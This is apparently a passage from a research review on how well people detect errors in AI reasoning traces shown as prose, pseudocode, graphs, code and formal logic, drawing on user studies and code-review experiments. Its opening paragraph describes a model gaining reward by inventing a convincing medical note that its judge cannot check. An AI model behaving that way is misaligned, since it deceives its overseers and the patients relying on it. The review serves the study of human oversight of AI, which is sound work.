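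The faulty set-up is still a useful warning for anyone training a translator. If the judge sees only the translation and not the medical notes it cites, the translator can earn a reward by inventing a convincing note. The prover-verifier games reduce this risk because the verifier learns from solutions the researchers have marked correct or incorrect. This training requires an answer key, which exists for school mathematics but not for a question such as what a patient would reasonably expect. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, people became no better at judging its solutions, though this result also comes from the flawed pilot.

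### Weaker models as stand-in readers

Having people judge every translation during training would be slow and expensive, so researchers use other models instead. In Kirchner and colleagues' study, contractors found the prover's solutions easier to judge as the prover learned to satisfy a small verifier, which is some evidence that this can work.

Roytburg and colleagues tested whether small models can also catch errors in the kind of traces that help them finish problems. For each strong model, they compared how useful its traces were with how well a weak model could judge whether they were correct. On competition mathematics, the more useful a model's traces were, the more often the weak model's flags were right (correlations of 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for natural ones). The weak model also tended to catch a larger share of the errors when the traces were more useful.

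The relationship was less consistent on other subjects. On logic questions from law school admission tests, more useful traces again made the weak model's flags more reliable, but the model caught no more of the inserted errors. On graduate-level science questions, the apparent benefit disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues controlled for trace length. They suggest that a small model can check a calculation by following it, but can't check a scientific fact it doesn't know. A human auditor without the relevant expertise would have the same problem.

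A stand-in reader can also succeed because the trace reveals the answer. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated their ranking of the models using only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared, and the order changed little. Anyone evaluating a translator would need a similar check, because a translator has the answer before it writes the first line.

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026), however, suggests that one trace might serve both the model and its readers. The researchers cut a model's trace off after 25, 50 or 75 percent of its length and gave each part to three other models of similar size. They rewarded the original model whenever one of these "listeners" continued the reasoning to the same answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

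Training for this alone reduced average accuracy by 3.2 percentage points for one model and 2.2 for another. Sivakumaran and colleagues then trained the models separately on correct answers, without directly training the reasoning text. This made both models more accurate than at the start, and left them only about 1 and 1.5 points below versions trained for correctness alone. That gap is much smaller than the 20 points in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, although the models, tasks and training methods all differed. The traces also became more legible, but a model scored their legibility, and no people tried to find errors in the traces.

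## Direct comparisons of how well people catch errors in different formats

Zhou et al. and Lim et al. both gave people model reasoning in several formats and counted the errors they caught. Zhou et al. included pseudocode, which looks like code but is written only for people to read. Lim et al. compared six arrangements of English prose. Neither study used a logic program, a planning language or a Python program that people could run.

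### The same solution as prose, pseudocode and a graph

Zhou and colleagues used solutions to school mathematics problems. Some solutions were correct, and the others each contained one planted error. The errors were of nine types, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a mistaken unit. A language model labelled the facts, steps and calculations in each solution. The researchers produced all four formats from this labelled version, so the reasoning and any error were the same in each.

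One display was static prose. The interactive prose display showed the problem and a summary of its numbers on the left, and the solution one step at a time on the right. Each quantity had its own colour on both sides, and readers could use buttons to step forwards and backwards. The pseudocode display had a similar layout, but each step was a line of pseudocode with a comment, and a panel listed the current value of every variable. The graph display showed quantities as boxes and operations as arrows between them, with some text underneath.

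The researchers randomly assigned each of 125 undergraduates to one display.

| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static prose | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive prose | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive pseudocode | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

People were significantly better at reaching the right verdict and locating the error with each of the three interactive displays than with static prose. Verdict accuracy did not differ significantly among the three displays.

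These results are stronger evidence about interactivity than about notation. Making prose interactive raised correct verdicts by 7.1 percentage points and localization by 13.2, while changing from interactive prose to interactive pseudocode added 1.9 and 0.8 points. The comparison between the two interactive displays doesn't isolate notation either, because the pseudocode display did not reveal the steps one at a time and had the extra panel of values. With a real Python program, an auditor would have to run the code or work through it by hand to get those values. The experiment didn't include a static pseudocode display, which would have helped to separate the effects of notation and interactivity.

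Nine of the ten solutions that each student saw were wrong, so a student could score high on accuracy just by marking most solutions wrong. Accuracy equals 0.9*d* + 0.1(1 − *f*), where *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. For static prose, *d* must be between 71 percent (if *f* is zero) and 82 percent (if *f* is one). For the graph, it must be between 84 and 95 percent. Readers of the graph therefore caught more errors whatever their false-alarm rate, but these figures don't show whether they were better at telling flawed solutions from correct ones. The localization results are stronger evidence that they were, because students couldn't locate an error just by suspecting that a solution was wrong.

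The paper also appears to contain a reporting error, since it gives the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for the overall tests of accuracy, localization and time. Three different measures are very unlikely to produce identical statistics, so at least two of these are probably copying mistakes. The result for time is the least believable, because the averages differ by less than seven seconds, individual times had standard deviations of about 40 seconds, and no pair of displays differed significantly. The comparisons with static prose have their own statistics, so the copying mistake may not affect them. But the evidence for interactive prose is weak, with p-values of 0.047 for accuracy and 0.045 for localization, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

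Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between displays for any single type of error. Each student saw each type only once, so there were about 31 judgements per type in each display. That may be too few to detect even a large improvement in catching missing steps, for example.

Other researchers have tried visual displays on longer reasoning traces. *ReTrace* (2025) reports that interactive visualizations did better than raw text on almost all of its evaluation questions, and that people found them less demanding. *When the Chain Breaks* combines two linked diagrams of a trace with automatic error detection. Its user evaluation consists of case studies and interviews, so it doesn't show whether the diagrams help people catch more errors.

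### Six arrangements of prose

Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 answer the same questions in six ways. The plain version reasons step by step. Plan-and-Solve states a plan and then carries it out, Least-to-Most answers a series of smaller questions, and Buffer of Thoughts applies a general template for that type of problem. Self-consistency samples several chains of reasoning and takes the most common answer. In the direct version, the researchers asked only for an answer.

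The questions covered school mathematics, logic and similar puzzles, and facts that the reader had to combine from supplied texts. The researchers kept only the 27 problems out of 140 that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats. They planted one error in some of the traces. Each of the 50 participants looked for errors in all six versions of one problem, a mix of flawed and correct traces.

| Format | Flawed traces flagged | Faulty step located | Correct traces flagged | Votes for most helpful overall |
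|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Self-consistency | 43 of 46 | 30 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 0 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Least-to-Most | 24 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 26 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

The paper reports localization accuracy of 95.5 percent for plain prose and 57.1 percent for Plan-and-Solve, but these figures exclude cases where people missed the error or chose "I cannot determine". Across all flawed traces, people correctly located the error in 87.5 percent of those in plain prose and 50 percent of those in Plan-and-Solve.

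People noticed almost every flawed trace in every format, so the formats differed mainly in how well people could locate the error. If people could locate errors equally well in plain prose and Plan-and-Solve, and the judgements were independent, a gap as large as the one observed between these two formats would occur by chance about 1 percent of the time. That is fairly strong evidence for a single comparison, but six formats make fifteen possible pairs, and one of them could easily show a large gap by chance.

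The difference in false alarms is much weaker evidence. Plan-and-Solve had three more false alarms than plain prose, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 40 percent of the time. Lim and colleagues also counted "I cannot determine" as flagging a trace, so some of them may have come from people who were unsure.

The researchers planted errors in all six formats for mathematics and puzzles, but for the factual questions they planted them only in Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts, whose layouts allowed a clean edit. The scores for those two formats therefore include a kind of error that the other four lack. This doesn't affect the comparison between plain prose and Plan-and-Solve, since neither had planted factual errors.

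A more serious problem for that comparison is that each of the two formats had only six flawed traces. GPT-5 had written a different text for each format, so the researchers had to plant each error separately, and the errors in Plan-and-Solve may have been harder to locate. Those errors seem to have been unusual in some way, because none of the 12 people who found the faulty step in a Plan-and-Solve trace chose the error type that the researchers had assigned to it. With plain prose, 10 of the 21 people who found the faulty step chose the assigned type.

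The plan could also make an error harder to locate. For the question about record 17, the plan might be to look for consent or a court order, and to check for a seal only if there is a court order. The solution would then follow this plan and release the record. The mistake is in the plan, but the wrong decision appears several lines later, so an auditor could reasonably mark either as the error.

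Seeing one problem six times probably made the errors easier to notice. Someone who had read a correct version knew roughly what the reasoning should be and could spot a later version that disagreed with it. Random ordering spread this advantage across the formats, but the advantage probably raised the detection rate in all of them, and an auditor who has only one trace wouldn't have it.

### Whether the two results conflict

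Static prose did worst in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, but people located errors best with plain prose in the one by Lim and colleagues. These findings are compatible because the two experiments compared prose with entirely different formats. Zhou and colleagues varied how people could view the same reasoning, while Lim and colleagues varied the text of the reasoning and kept the display the same.

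The two studies' scores can't be compared directly either, because the problems, the planted errors and the way people saw the traces all differed. People located the error in 66 percent of cases with static prose in one study and in 87.5 percent with plain prose in the other. That difference is larger than the gap between static prose and the graph.

Both results may have the same explanation, which is that readers do better when a display separates the steps and makes it easy to see where each number came from, as the colours and the graph did. They may do worse when the format adds text that they also have to check, such as a plan or a general template. Neither experiment tested this, and Lim and colleagues point out that their formats also differed in length, wording and detail, any of which could explain their result. One way to test the explanation would be to show Plan-and-Solve traces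 in the interactive prose display.

The only direct evidence comparing prose with code is the small difference between interactive prose and interactive pseudocode, which suggests that undergraduates can check short calculations about as well in either format. It doesn't show how well they would check a long Python program, or a rule in which the grouping of `and` and `or` matters.

### What people prefer and what helps them

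In the study by Zhou and colleagues, students' ratings broadly matched their performance. Students who used the graph found the most errors and gave the highest ratings for understanding the solution, finding errors and overall satisfaction. But the pseudocode display scored highest for engagement, and interactive prose scored highest on whether students would want to study mathematics that way. Each student used only one display, so no student was comparing the four.

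Lim and colleagues asked people who had used all six formats which one they preferred, and conclude that preference is a poor guide to performance. That holds for the overall vote, which Plan-and-Solve narrowly won, but the same people also answered more specific questions. When asked which format made incorrect steps easiest to detect, 16 chose plain prose and 6 chose Plan-and-Solve. When asked which made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, 13 chose Least-to-Most, 10 chose plain prose and 5 chose Plan-and-Solve. People also located the error most often in Least-to-Most and plain prose.

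People therefore seem to have had some sense of which formats helped them find mistakes, even though a different format got the most votes overall. Lim and colleagues are more pessimistic because Least-to-Most, which people also rated best for critical evaluation, had the highest false-alarm rate. But people wrongly flagged 5 of 24 correct traces in that format and 5 of 26 in Plan-and-Solve, which is too small a difference to support much of a conclusion. A developer who can't run a detection experiment would probably learn more by asking readers which format makes errors easiest to find than by asking which one they like.

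### Database queries with and without explanations

Researchers have also studied people checking code that a model wrote from a request in English. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024), 26 people tried to repair faulty queries in SQL, the standard language for retrieving information from databases. Nine had little or no experience with SQL, ten knew the basics and seven were experienced.

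Each query came with one of four kinds of support. People could edit the SQL directly, read a step-by-step explanation in English with intermediate results, look at a graph of the query, or discuss it with a chatbot. They correctly repaired 55 percent of queries by direct editing, 56 percent with the explanation, 60 percent with the graph and 53 percent with the chatbot. The differences were not significant. But half the participants ranked the explanation as the most useful of the four, and nobody ranked it last.

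This looks like another case of people preferring a format that doesn't help them, but the way the study counted queries could have hidden a benefit. If someone ignored the explanation, graph or chatbot, the researchers counted that query as direct editing. Experienced users ignored the explanation for about half of the queries that offered it, while beginners ignored it for 14 percent. The direct-editing results therefore include a larger share of work by people who already knew SQL.

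The study also measured repair, which requires more than finding the error. Most participants said the explanation helped them identify the faulty part of a query, but half said it didn't help them fix that part. The explanation tool let them replace a wrong column or table from a menu, but they had to edit the query by hand to add, delete or rearrange a clause. An auditor who only has to report an error might benefit more from the explanation. The study can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, because every query was wrong.

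### Checking spreadsheets and data analyses

In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) studied 24 spreadsheet users who asked for calculations in English. A model turned each request into Python, and the system ran the code and showed participants the result but not the code itself. For half of the participants, a conventional program also translated the Python back into short steps in English.

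In one task, people had to find how many Super Bowls, the championship games of American football, the New Orleans team had won. For one participant, the model wrote this line:

```python
df[df['Host City'] == 'New Orleans']['Winner'].count()
```

The code counted the games played in New Orleans, whoever won them. The first step of the English version selected the rows where the host city was New Orleans. One participant, with very little or no programming experience, said they had noticed from the steps that the system was using "Host City" and had pointed it to the "Winner" column instead. A conventional program derived the steps from the code, so they described what the code did, whereas a model writing its own explanation might have described what the code was supposed to do.

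The measured benefits were small. Everyone in both groups completed all three tasks, and the groups didn't differ significantly in time taken or number of requests. The tables had only 20 to 30 rows, so people could often check the result by looking at the data. The clearest difference came after partly correct results, when people who saw the steps moved on to the next part of the task 19 times, compared with 7 times in the other group. The researchers think this happened because the steps made it easier to see what the system had already done correctly.

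In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), Gu, Shang and colleagues gave 22 professionals a model's analyses along with its code, an English explanation, and tables of the original, intermediate and final data, and let them choose what to read. The study describes how the analysts worked but doesn't compare how many errors they caught with each format.

In 41 of their 52 checks, the analysts started with the model's procedure, reading the explanation or the code. The interface hid the code until they asked for it, which may have encouraged them to read the explanation first. Overall, they used the code and the explanation about equally often. Several who didn't know Python managed by relying on other knowledge. One worked out how to do the task in SQL and compared those steps with the explanation and the comments in the code.

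Once the analysts suspected a problem, they often checked the data. In one task, the model had to list the top-rated Nivea products but left out the brand "Nivea Men". One analyst found the omission by looking through the data tables. Reading the code more carefully might not have helped, because code that selects "Nivea" doesn't show that the data lists "Nivea Men" as a separate brand.

Reading both the code and the explanation can also falsely reassure people. A company wanted to know how many different products customers had returned, but the model counted returned units, so two returns of the same product counted twice. One analyst used the explanation and the code to work out what the answer should be, saw that the result matched, and approved it. The explanation and the code came from the same misunderstanding, so their agreement was not independent evidence. An auditor who gets a Python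 program and a prose explanation of it from the same model faces the same risk.

### When checking costs less than redoing the work

An auditor can often check an answer by solving the problem again, so reading the model's reasoning is worthwhile only if it takes less effort or catches errors that a second attempt would miss. Fok and Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people will do this only if the effort is low enough. Lim and colleagues cite both claims as reasons to study how a trace is presented.

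On this view, the two main experiments tested formats on problems where format matters least. The students in the study by Zhou and colleagues spent about a minute on each solution to problems meant for children in elementary and middle school, and many could probably have solved the problems themselves in that time. Lim and colleagues' participants flagged 25 of 26 flawed traces even when the prompt had asked GPT-5 for a direct answer, so they may have been relying on their own solutions or on the other versions they had seen. Format could matter more for a problem that takes an expert a day to solve, but these experiments don't show which format would help.

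The SQL study gives some evidence that an explanation can take more time than it saves. When people repaired easy queries correctly, they took an average of 32 seconds by editing directly, 56 with the explanation, 79 with the graph and 96 with the chatbot. One experienced participant called breaking queries into steps redundant because most errors were visible at first glance. For harder queries, the differences in time were not significant. An English explanation of a program may therefore be worth reading only for people who can't read the code.

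Which format is quicker to check also depends on how often the auditor will reuse the same reasoning. Suppose checking a prose trace takes one minute per hospital record, while checking the `may_release` function takes ten minutes once, plus 12 seconds per record to check the inputs. The function is then quicker overall if there are 13 or more records. Zhou et al. and Lim et al. used a separate piece of reasoning for every question, so their experiments could not measure this advantage of a reusable program.

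## What experiments on reading code show

Since the 1970s, researchers have measured how well programmers check each other's code. Most of these experiments used real programming languages and trained readers, and some used programs of several hundred lines, so they resemble auditing a long Python trace more closely than the pseudocode experiment by Zhou and colleagues does. The results probably overestimate how well auditors who seldom read code would do.

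### How many errors readers find

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for errors in three ways. In code reading, people worked out what each small part of a program did, combined these parts into a description of the whole, and compared that with the specification, all without running the program. In functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification, ran the program and looked for wrong outputs, without ever seeing the code. In structural testing, they read the code, wrote tests to run every statement, and saw the specification only afterwards.

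Each person used all three methods, each on a different program. The four programs were between 145 and 365 lines long and had no comments. They contained 34 errors in total, many of them left over from the programs' original development. On average, people found half of the errors in a program, though individual results ranged from none to all. The professionals took an average of two and three-quarter hours per program.

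| | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found per program (professionals) | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Errors found per hour (professionals) | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Omissions found (everyone) | 56% | 61% | 39% |
| Interface errors found (everyone) | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Control errors found (everyone) | 43% | 67% | 49% |

The professionals found the most errors by reading, although they were more used to functional testing. In one group of students, reading and functional testing did equally well, and in the other there was no difference between the three methods. Basili (1997), in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies*, suggests that earlier experiments had found very little difference between reading and testing because the people in them had no defined way of reading.

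How well reading works also depends on the type of error. A control error, such as a wrong condition, sends the program down the wrong path. The faulty condition in `may_release` would count as one. People found 43 percent of control errors by reading the code and 67 percent by testing it against the specification. This supports testing the function against the hospital's rule instead of relying on someone to read the line correctly.

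Code readers found omissions about as often as errors in code that was present (56 percent and 54 percent), but this is weak evidence because only 10 of the 34 errors were omissions. A missing condition leaves nothing on the page to notice. Comparing the program with a specification may have helped readers find omissions, since the specification includes what the code leaves out.

People who test a program can miss errors even when they are visible in the output. The testers' inputs made 68 percent of the errors visible, but people noticed only 70 percent of those. An auditor can therefore run a program, see a wrong answer and accept it.

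After each session, the professionals estimated what share of the errors they had found. On average, they estimated 75 percent but had found 50 percent. The code readers' estimates followed their actual results closely (a correlation of 0.79), so they could tell when a program needed another look. The functional testers' estimates were unrelated to their results. According to Basili, the readers thought they had found about half of the errors, and the functional testers thought they had found nearly all of them. Even so, more than 90 percent of the participants believed that functional testing had worked best, so preference was again a poor guide to performance.

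After that study, NASA's software group made code reading part of its normal process, but to its surprise the number of defects hardly fell. Basili and colleagues suspected that developers were reading less carefully because they expected later tests to catch whatever they missed. Their experiment found that developers read more effectively when they knew they could not test afterwards. Auditors could likewise read a trace less carefully if they know that an interpreter, a validator or another model will also check it.

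A second reader can catch many errors that the first one misses. In a later NASA project that Basili describes, two developers read all of the code, but only 26 percent of the errors were found by both. Basili took this as a sign that they had not applied the reading technique well, but chance alone would produce roughly the same overlap. If two people work independently and each catches half of the errors, both will catch the same quarter, and together they will catch three quarters.

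Basili and Selby's measures do not include false alarms, but a later experiment counted them. Thirty hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known security flaws. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so good and bad reviewers may have differed partly in how readily they reported a flaw.

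### What reviewers look for and what they see first

In code review, a colleague reads a proposed change to a program before it goes into use. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review a change with two security flaws. The change wrote sensitive user information into an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break. The researchers randomly varied the instructions.

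| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the leak | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the change | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a general security checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a checklist tailored to the change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61 percent for the last figure, but gives the count as 28 of 41, which is 68 percent.)

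Asking people to look for security problems made a large difference, while the checklists added nothing significant. Reviewers given this instruction were roughly three times as likely to detect the weak algorithm. Braz and colleagues describe them as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio. The results don't show whether the instruction led to more false alarms.

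The reviewers' explanations suggest why a checklist did so little. Some reviewers without the security instruction said they had been thinking about the code's structure or readability, which an instruction can correct. But a reminder to check the algorithm doesn't help someone who doesn't know it is weak. Most reviewers who had a checklist and still missed the weak algorithm said they lacked the knowledge, and one had judged MD5 to be a good choice.

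An auditor of record 17 might likewise do better with the question "Could this ever release a sealed record?" than with "Is this correct?" Whoever writes the narrower question, though, has to know which mistakes matter most. This is often clear in advance for a hospital's policy, but it may not be for a model's answer to an unfamiliar question. An auditor looking for one kind of error might also miss another.

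The order of the material also matters. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) planted two unrelated defects in two files and varied which file came first. Among the 106 participants, position made no difference for one type of defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64 percent lower when its file came last. If half of the reviewers would find that defect when its file came first, only about 26 percent would find it when its file came last.

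Bacchelli (2022) reports that in more than half of reviews, the reviewer started with the file the software displayed first. Reviewers were only about half as likely to discuss a test file when it came with the main code. This is a concern for reasoning in Python, because a model can write both the program and its tests, and a test based on the same misreading as the program will pass. Auditors who work in pairs could read the material in different orders. That is easy with an answer-set program, where the order of the rules doesn't affect the result, but a Python program usually makes sense in only one order.

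### Names that help and names that reassure

People find errors faster when variable names are full words. In *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend* (Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt, 2018), 72 professional developers looked for defects in short pieces of C# code. Each developer saw some code with full words as names, some with abbreviations and some with single letters. They were about 19 percent faster with full words, and their speed did not differ significantly between abbreviations and single letters.

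*Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* compares short words with longer, more descriptive names. The 88 Java developers found an error of meaning about 14 percent faster with the descriptive names. They also spent more time on the lines before the error and changed direction less often as they read. The benefit disappeared when they only had to find a syntax error. The result for errors of meaning is the relevant one for auditors of a program that already runs, because those are the errors they are looking for.

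Both results concern speed, and other experiments found no benefit. In four experiments reported by Scanniello (2017), a total of 100 people fixed faults in C and Java programs equally well with abbreviated names and full words. In interviews, developers described working more methodically when the names were abbreviated, and they seldom needed to work out what an abbreviation stood for. *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021) concludes from the research that single letters can also be clear enough in some cases.

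A descriptive name may save the reader from working out what a variable contains, which would explain these findings. That is useful when the name is accurate, but it also means the reader checks less. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017), Avidan and Feitelson gave nine professional developers six methods from real software, with either the original variable names or single letters. For three of the six methods, the original names didn't help, and the researchers attributed this to poor or even misleading names.

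Names deserve particular suspicion when a model has written them. A model usually picks fluent, descriptive names, and it picks them to match what it believes the code does. Suppose it had stored its decision about record 17 like this:

```python
allowed_and_not_sealed = consented or court_order and not sealed
```

The name `allowed_and_not_sealed` misdescribes the condition the auditor is supposed to verify. Someone who later reads `if allowed_and_not_sealed:` will have no reason to go back to the definition. With a name such as `x`, the auditor would at least have to look. It might help to have the auditor first read the important conditions with neutral names, then compare them with the model's names. This would take longer, and the experiments on naming did not test it.

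### Small constructs that people misread

Researchers have studied errors like the precedence error in `may_release`. In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) collected very small code patterns that make people misjudge what a program does, which they called "atoms of confusion". They asked 73 participants to predict what short pieces of C code would do, some containing a pattern and some written to do the same thing without it. People made significantly more mistakes when the pattern was present. In a second experiment, with longer programs, 43 people made more mistakes when the patterns were left in than when they were removed.

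One of the patterns was an expression that relies on the order of precedence instead of brackets, such as `consented or court_order and not sealed` in Python. With brackets, this becomes `consented or (court_order and not sealed)`. This version is still wrong, but now the auditor can see that the seal affects only the court order. A conventional program could add such brackets to everything a model writes, because it can work out the grouping from Python's rules. This may be the easiest improvement to legibility that any of the experiments on code suggests.

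Adding the brackets would solve only part of the problem, though. Participants in these experiments had to say what the code did, whereas an auditor also has to know what it should do. An auditor who has misread the hospital's rule will approve the line just as readily with the brackets as without them.

The size of the effect varies a lot between patterns. *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (2021) repeated the experiment with 14 patterns and 132 computer science students, who were beginners, as many auditors of reasoning would be. Seven of the patterns made mistakes more likely, by factors of between 2.7 and 56. The other seven had no clear effect, so a list of confusing constructs for one language can't simply be carried over to another.

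These patterns are common in large programs. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) examined 14 popular C and C++ projects and found one of them about every 23 lines. The patterns were strongly associated with changes that fixed bugs. This doesn't prove that they caused the bugs, since difficult code might contain more of both. The rate in Python probably differs, because Python lacks some of the patterns, such as C's `++` operator, which changes a variable in the middle of an expression.

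### What declared types catch

Languages with static typing require the programmer to declare the type of each value, such as text, a number or true/false, and reject a program that mixes them up. Python allows such declarations but doesn't enforce them. PDDL has a simple form of static typing, which prevented the delivery robot from picking up a place.

In *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability* (2014), Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues had 33 people work on programs with and without static types. The types helped people understand undocumented code and fix type errors. They didn't help people fix errors where the program runs but does the wrong thing.

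The error about record 17 is of the second kind. Consent, court order and seal are all true/false values, so every way of combining them has the right type. Type checking would also fail to catch the mistaken minus sign in the bakery program, where every value is a number. An auditor can see from declared types what goes into a function and what comes out, which is useful in a long program, but software could find most of the errors that types reveal without a person.

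### Why readability formulas are a poor substitute

The best-known attempt to measure the legibility of code automatically is *Learning a Metric for Code Readability* (2010), by Buse and Weimer. They had 120 people rate 100 short pieces of Java code on a five-point scale. For each piece, they counted simple features such as the length of the lines, the number of names, and the amount of indentation, comments and blank space. They then trained a statistical model to predict from these counts whether people would find the code more or less readable. The model was right about 80 percent of the time, which was better than the average person did at predicting the group's judgement.

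The formula therefore predicts ratings. Its inputs don't include what the code is for, so it can't predict whether a reader would spot a mistake. The correct version of `may_release` differs from the faulty one by only a pair of brackets, so any score based on line length and blank space would be almost the same for both.

Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues tested whether such measures predict understanding in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2017). They asked 46 people to read eight pieces of code each, timed them, and checked whether they had understood the code. They then compared the 324 results with more than a hundred measures, including readability and complexity. None captured how well people understood the code.

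The same gap exists between ratings of prose traces and how well people find errors in them. A developer who trained a model to score well on a readability formula would get short lines and generous spacing. The model might also learn to hide a complicated condition inside a tidy function, since that would improve the score too.

### What brain imaging adds

Supporters of prose sometimes assume that reading code is an unnatural version of reading text, and supporters of Python sometimes assume that a good program "reads like English". Brain imaging gives some evidence on how similar reading code is to reading text. In *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (2020), Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues scanned 24 people who knew Python while they worked out what short programs would produce. The same people also solved equivalent problems written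 in English.

The programs strongly activated the "multiple demand" network, brain regions that people use for many kinds of difficult thinking, including arithmetic and logic puzzles. The network that processes language responded strongly to the English problems but only weakly to the code. A second experiment with ScratchJr, a graphical language for children, showed a similar pattern.

So people process a Python program differently from English prose, even when the names in it are English words, and being good at reading one doesn't guarantee being good at reading the other. The experiment doesn't show which format is better for auditing, because more activity in the multiple demand network could mean that code is harder to follow or that people follow it more closely. The participants also had no errors to find, and they all knew how to program.

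### Reviewing code that a model wrote

Since 2025, the amount of code has become as much of a problem for reviewers as unclear code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company had labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews, as written by AI. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. The typical change had also grown from 35 to 61 lines.

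| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Among the changes that people reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44 to 31 percent. Most of the extra work seems to have gone into silent approvals, though a reviewer can read a change closely and still approve it without comment. Human review fell partly because the company chose to let software approve certain changes.

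The decline seems to come from there being too many changes to review, rather than from reviewers trusting AI-written code more or thinking less of it. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the others. They also received about 9 percent more comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from the first review to acceptance, so reviewers did pay attention to individual changes.

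The company did not undo a larger share of its changes than before. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that this measure would miss many defects. A company can undo a faulty change only after somebody notices the fault, so the share can stay low for a while when people are checking less. The data also come from a single company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a strong push to use them.

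The evidence from public projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 code collections from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. But the gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors account for it. Among the contributors who submitted the most changes, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. AI agents were not yet in use in early 2024, so high volume went with less review even before them.

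In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of respondents used AI to understand a change or guide their review. The survey offers no evidence that this solves the problem of volume, and interviews suggest that people adopt AI for review because they already have too much to read. A model's explanation can also repeat the misunderstanding behind the code, as with the analyst who approved a count of returned units.

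These studies measure whether people looked at the code, not how many errors they caught. The closest thing to a detection rate comes from Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which students approved about 30 percent of the wrong programs even before the model's training. A reviewer with twice the usual workload would probably do worse.

### Short programs and readers who don't program

The programs that a model writes to answer a question are often much shorter than those in Basili and Selby's experiment. The bakery program had four lines, and `may_release` had two. An auditor can read every line of such a program closely, so detection rates should be higher than 50 percent. But people misread equally short pieces of code in the experiments on confusing constructs, so a compact condition can still be hard to read.

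Software reviewers also tend to know the product they are reviewing, while an auditor of reasoning may see a question about hospital records and then one about tax. An auditor who doesn't know the subject can miss an error even in a readable trace, just as some reviewers could read the code but didn't know that MD5 was weak. A prose trace would have the same problem, though it might have included the model's reason for choosing MD5.

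The largest gap in this evidence is that all of the experiments used programmers or students of programming, so they can't show how a hospital records clerk would do with `may_release`. Functional testing might work for the clerk, because the testers in Basili and Selby's experiment never saw the code. The professionals still found 4.5 errors per program that way, compared with 5.1 by reading. They had learned how to choose inputs that reveal errors, which a clerk would not have done, but a short program with three yes-or-no inputs has only eight combinations, so nobody has to choose. The clerk could look at a table of all eight with the function's answer for each, and mark the two in which the hospital would release a sealed record.

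## What experiments on reading formal logic and plans show

Researchers often describe formal logic as readable without checking whether people can read it. In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that linked temporal logic with words such as "interpretable" and "explainable". They found 25 that claimed people could understand the formulas. Three of these cited social science research, and none reported a test on anyone but the authors. Tests are still scarce. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 students rated how well model-written specifications helped them understand programs, but they did not look for errors. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a plan to compare the readability of two formal languages, but has no results yet.

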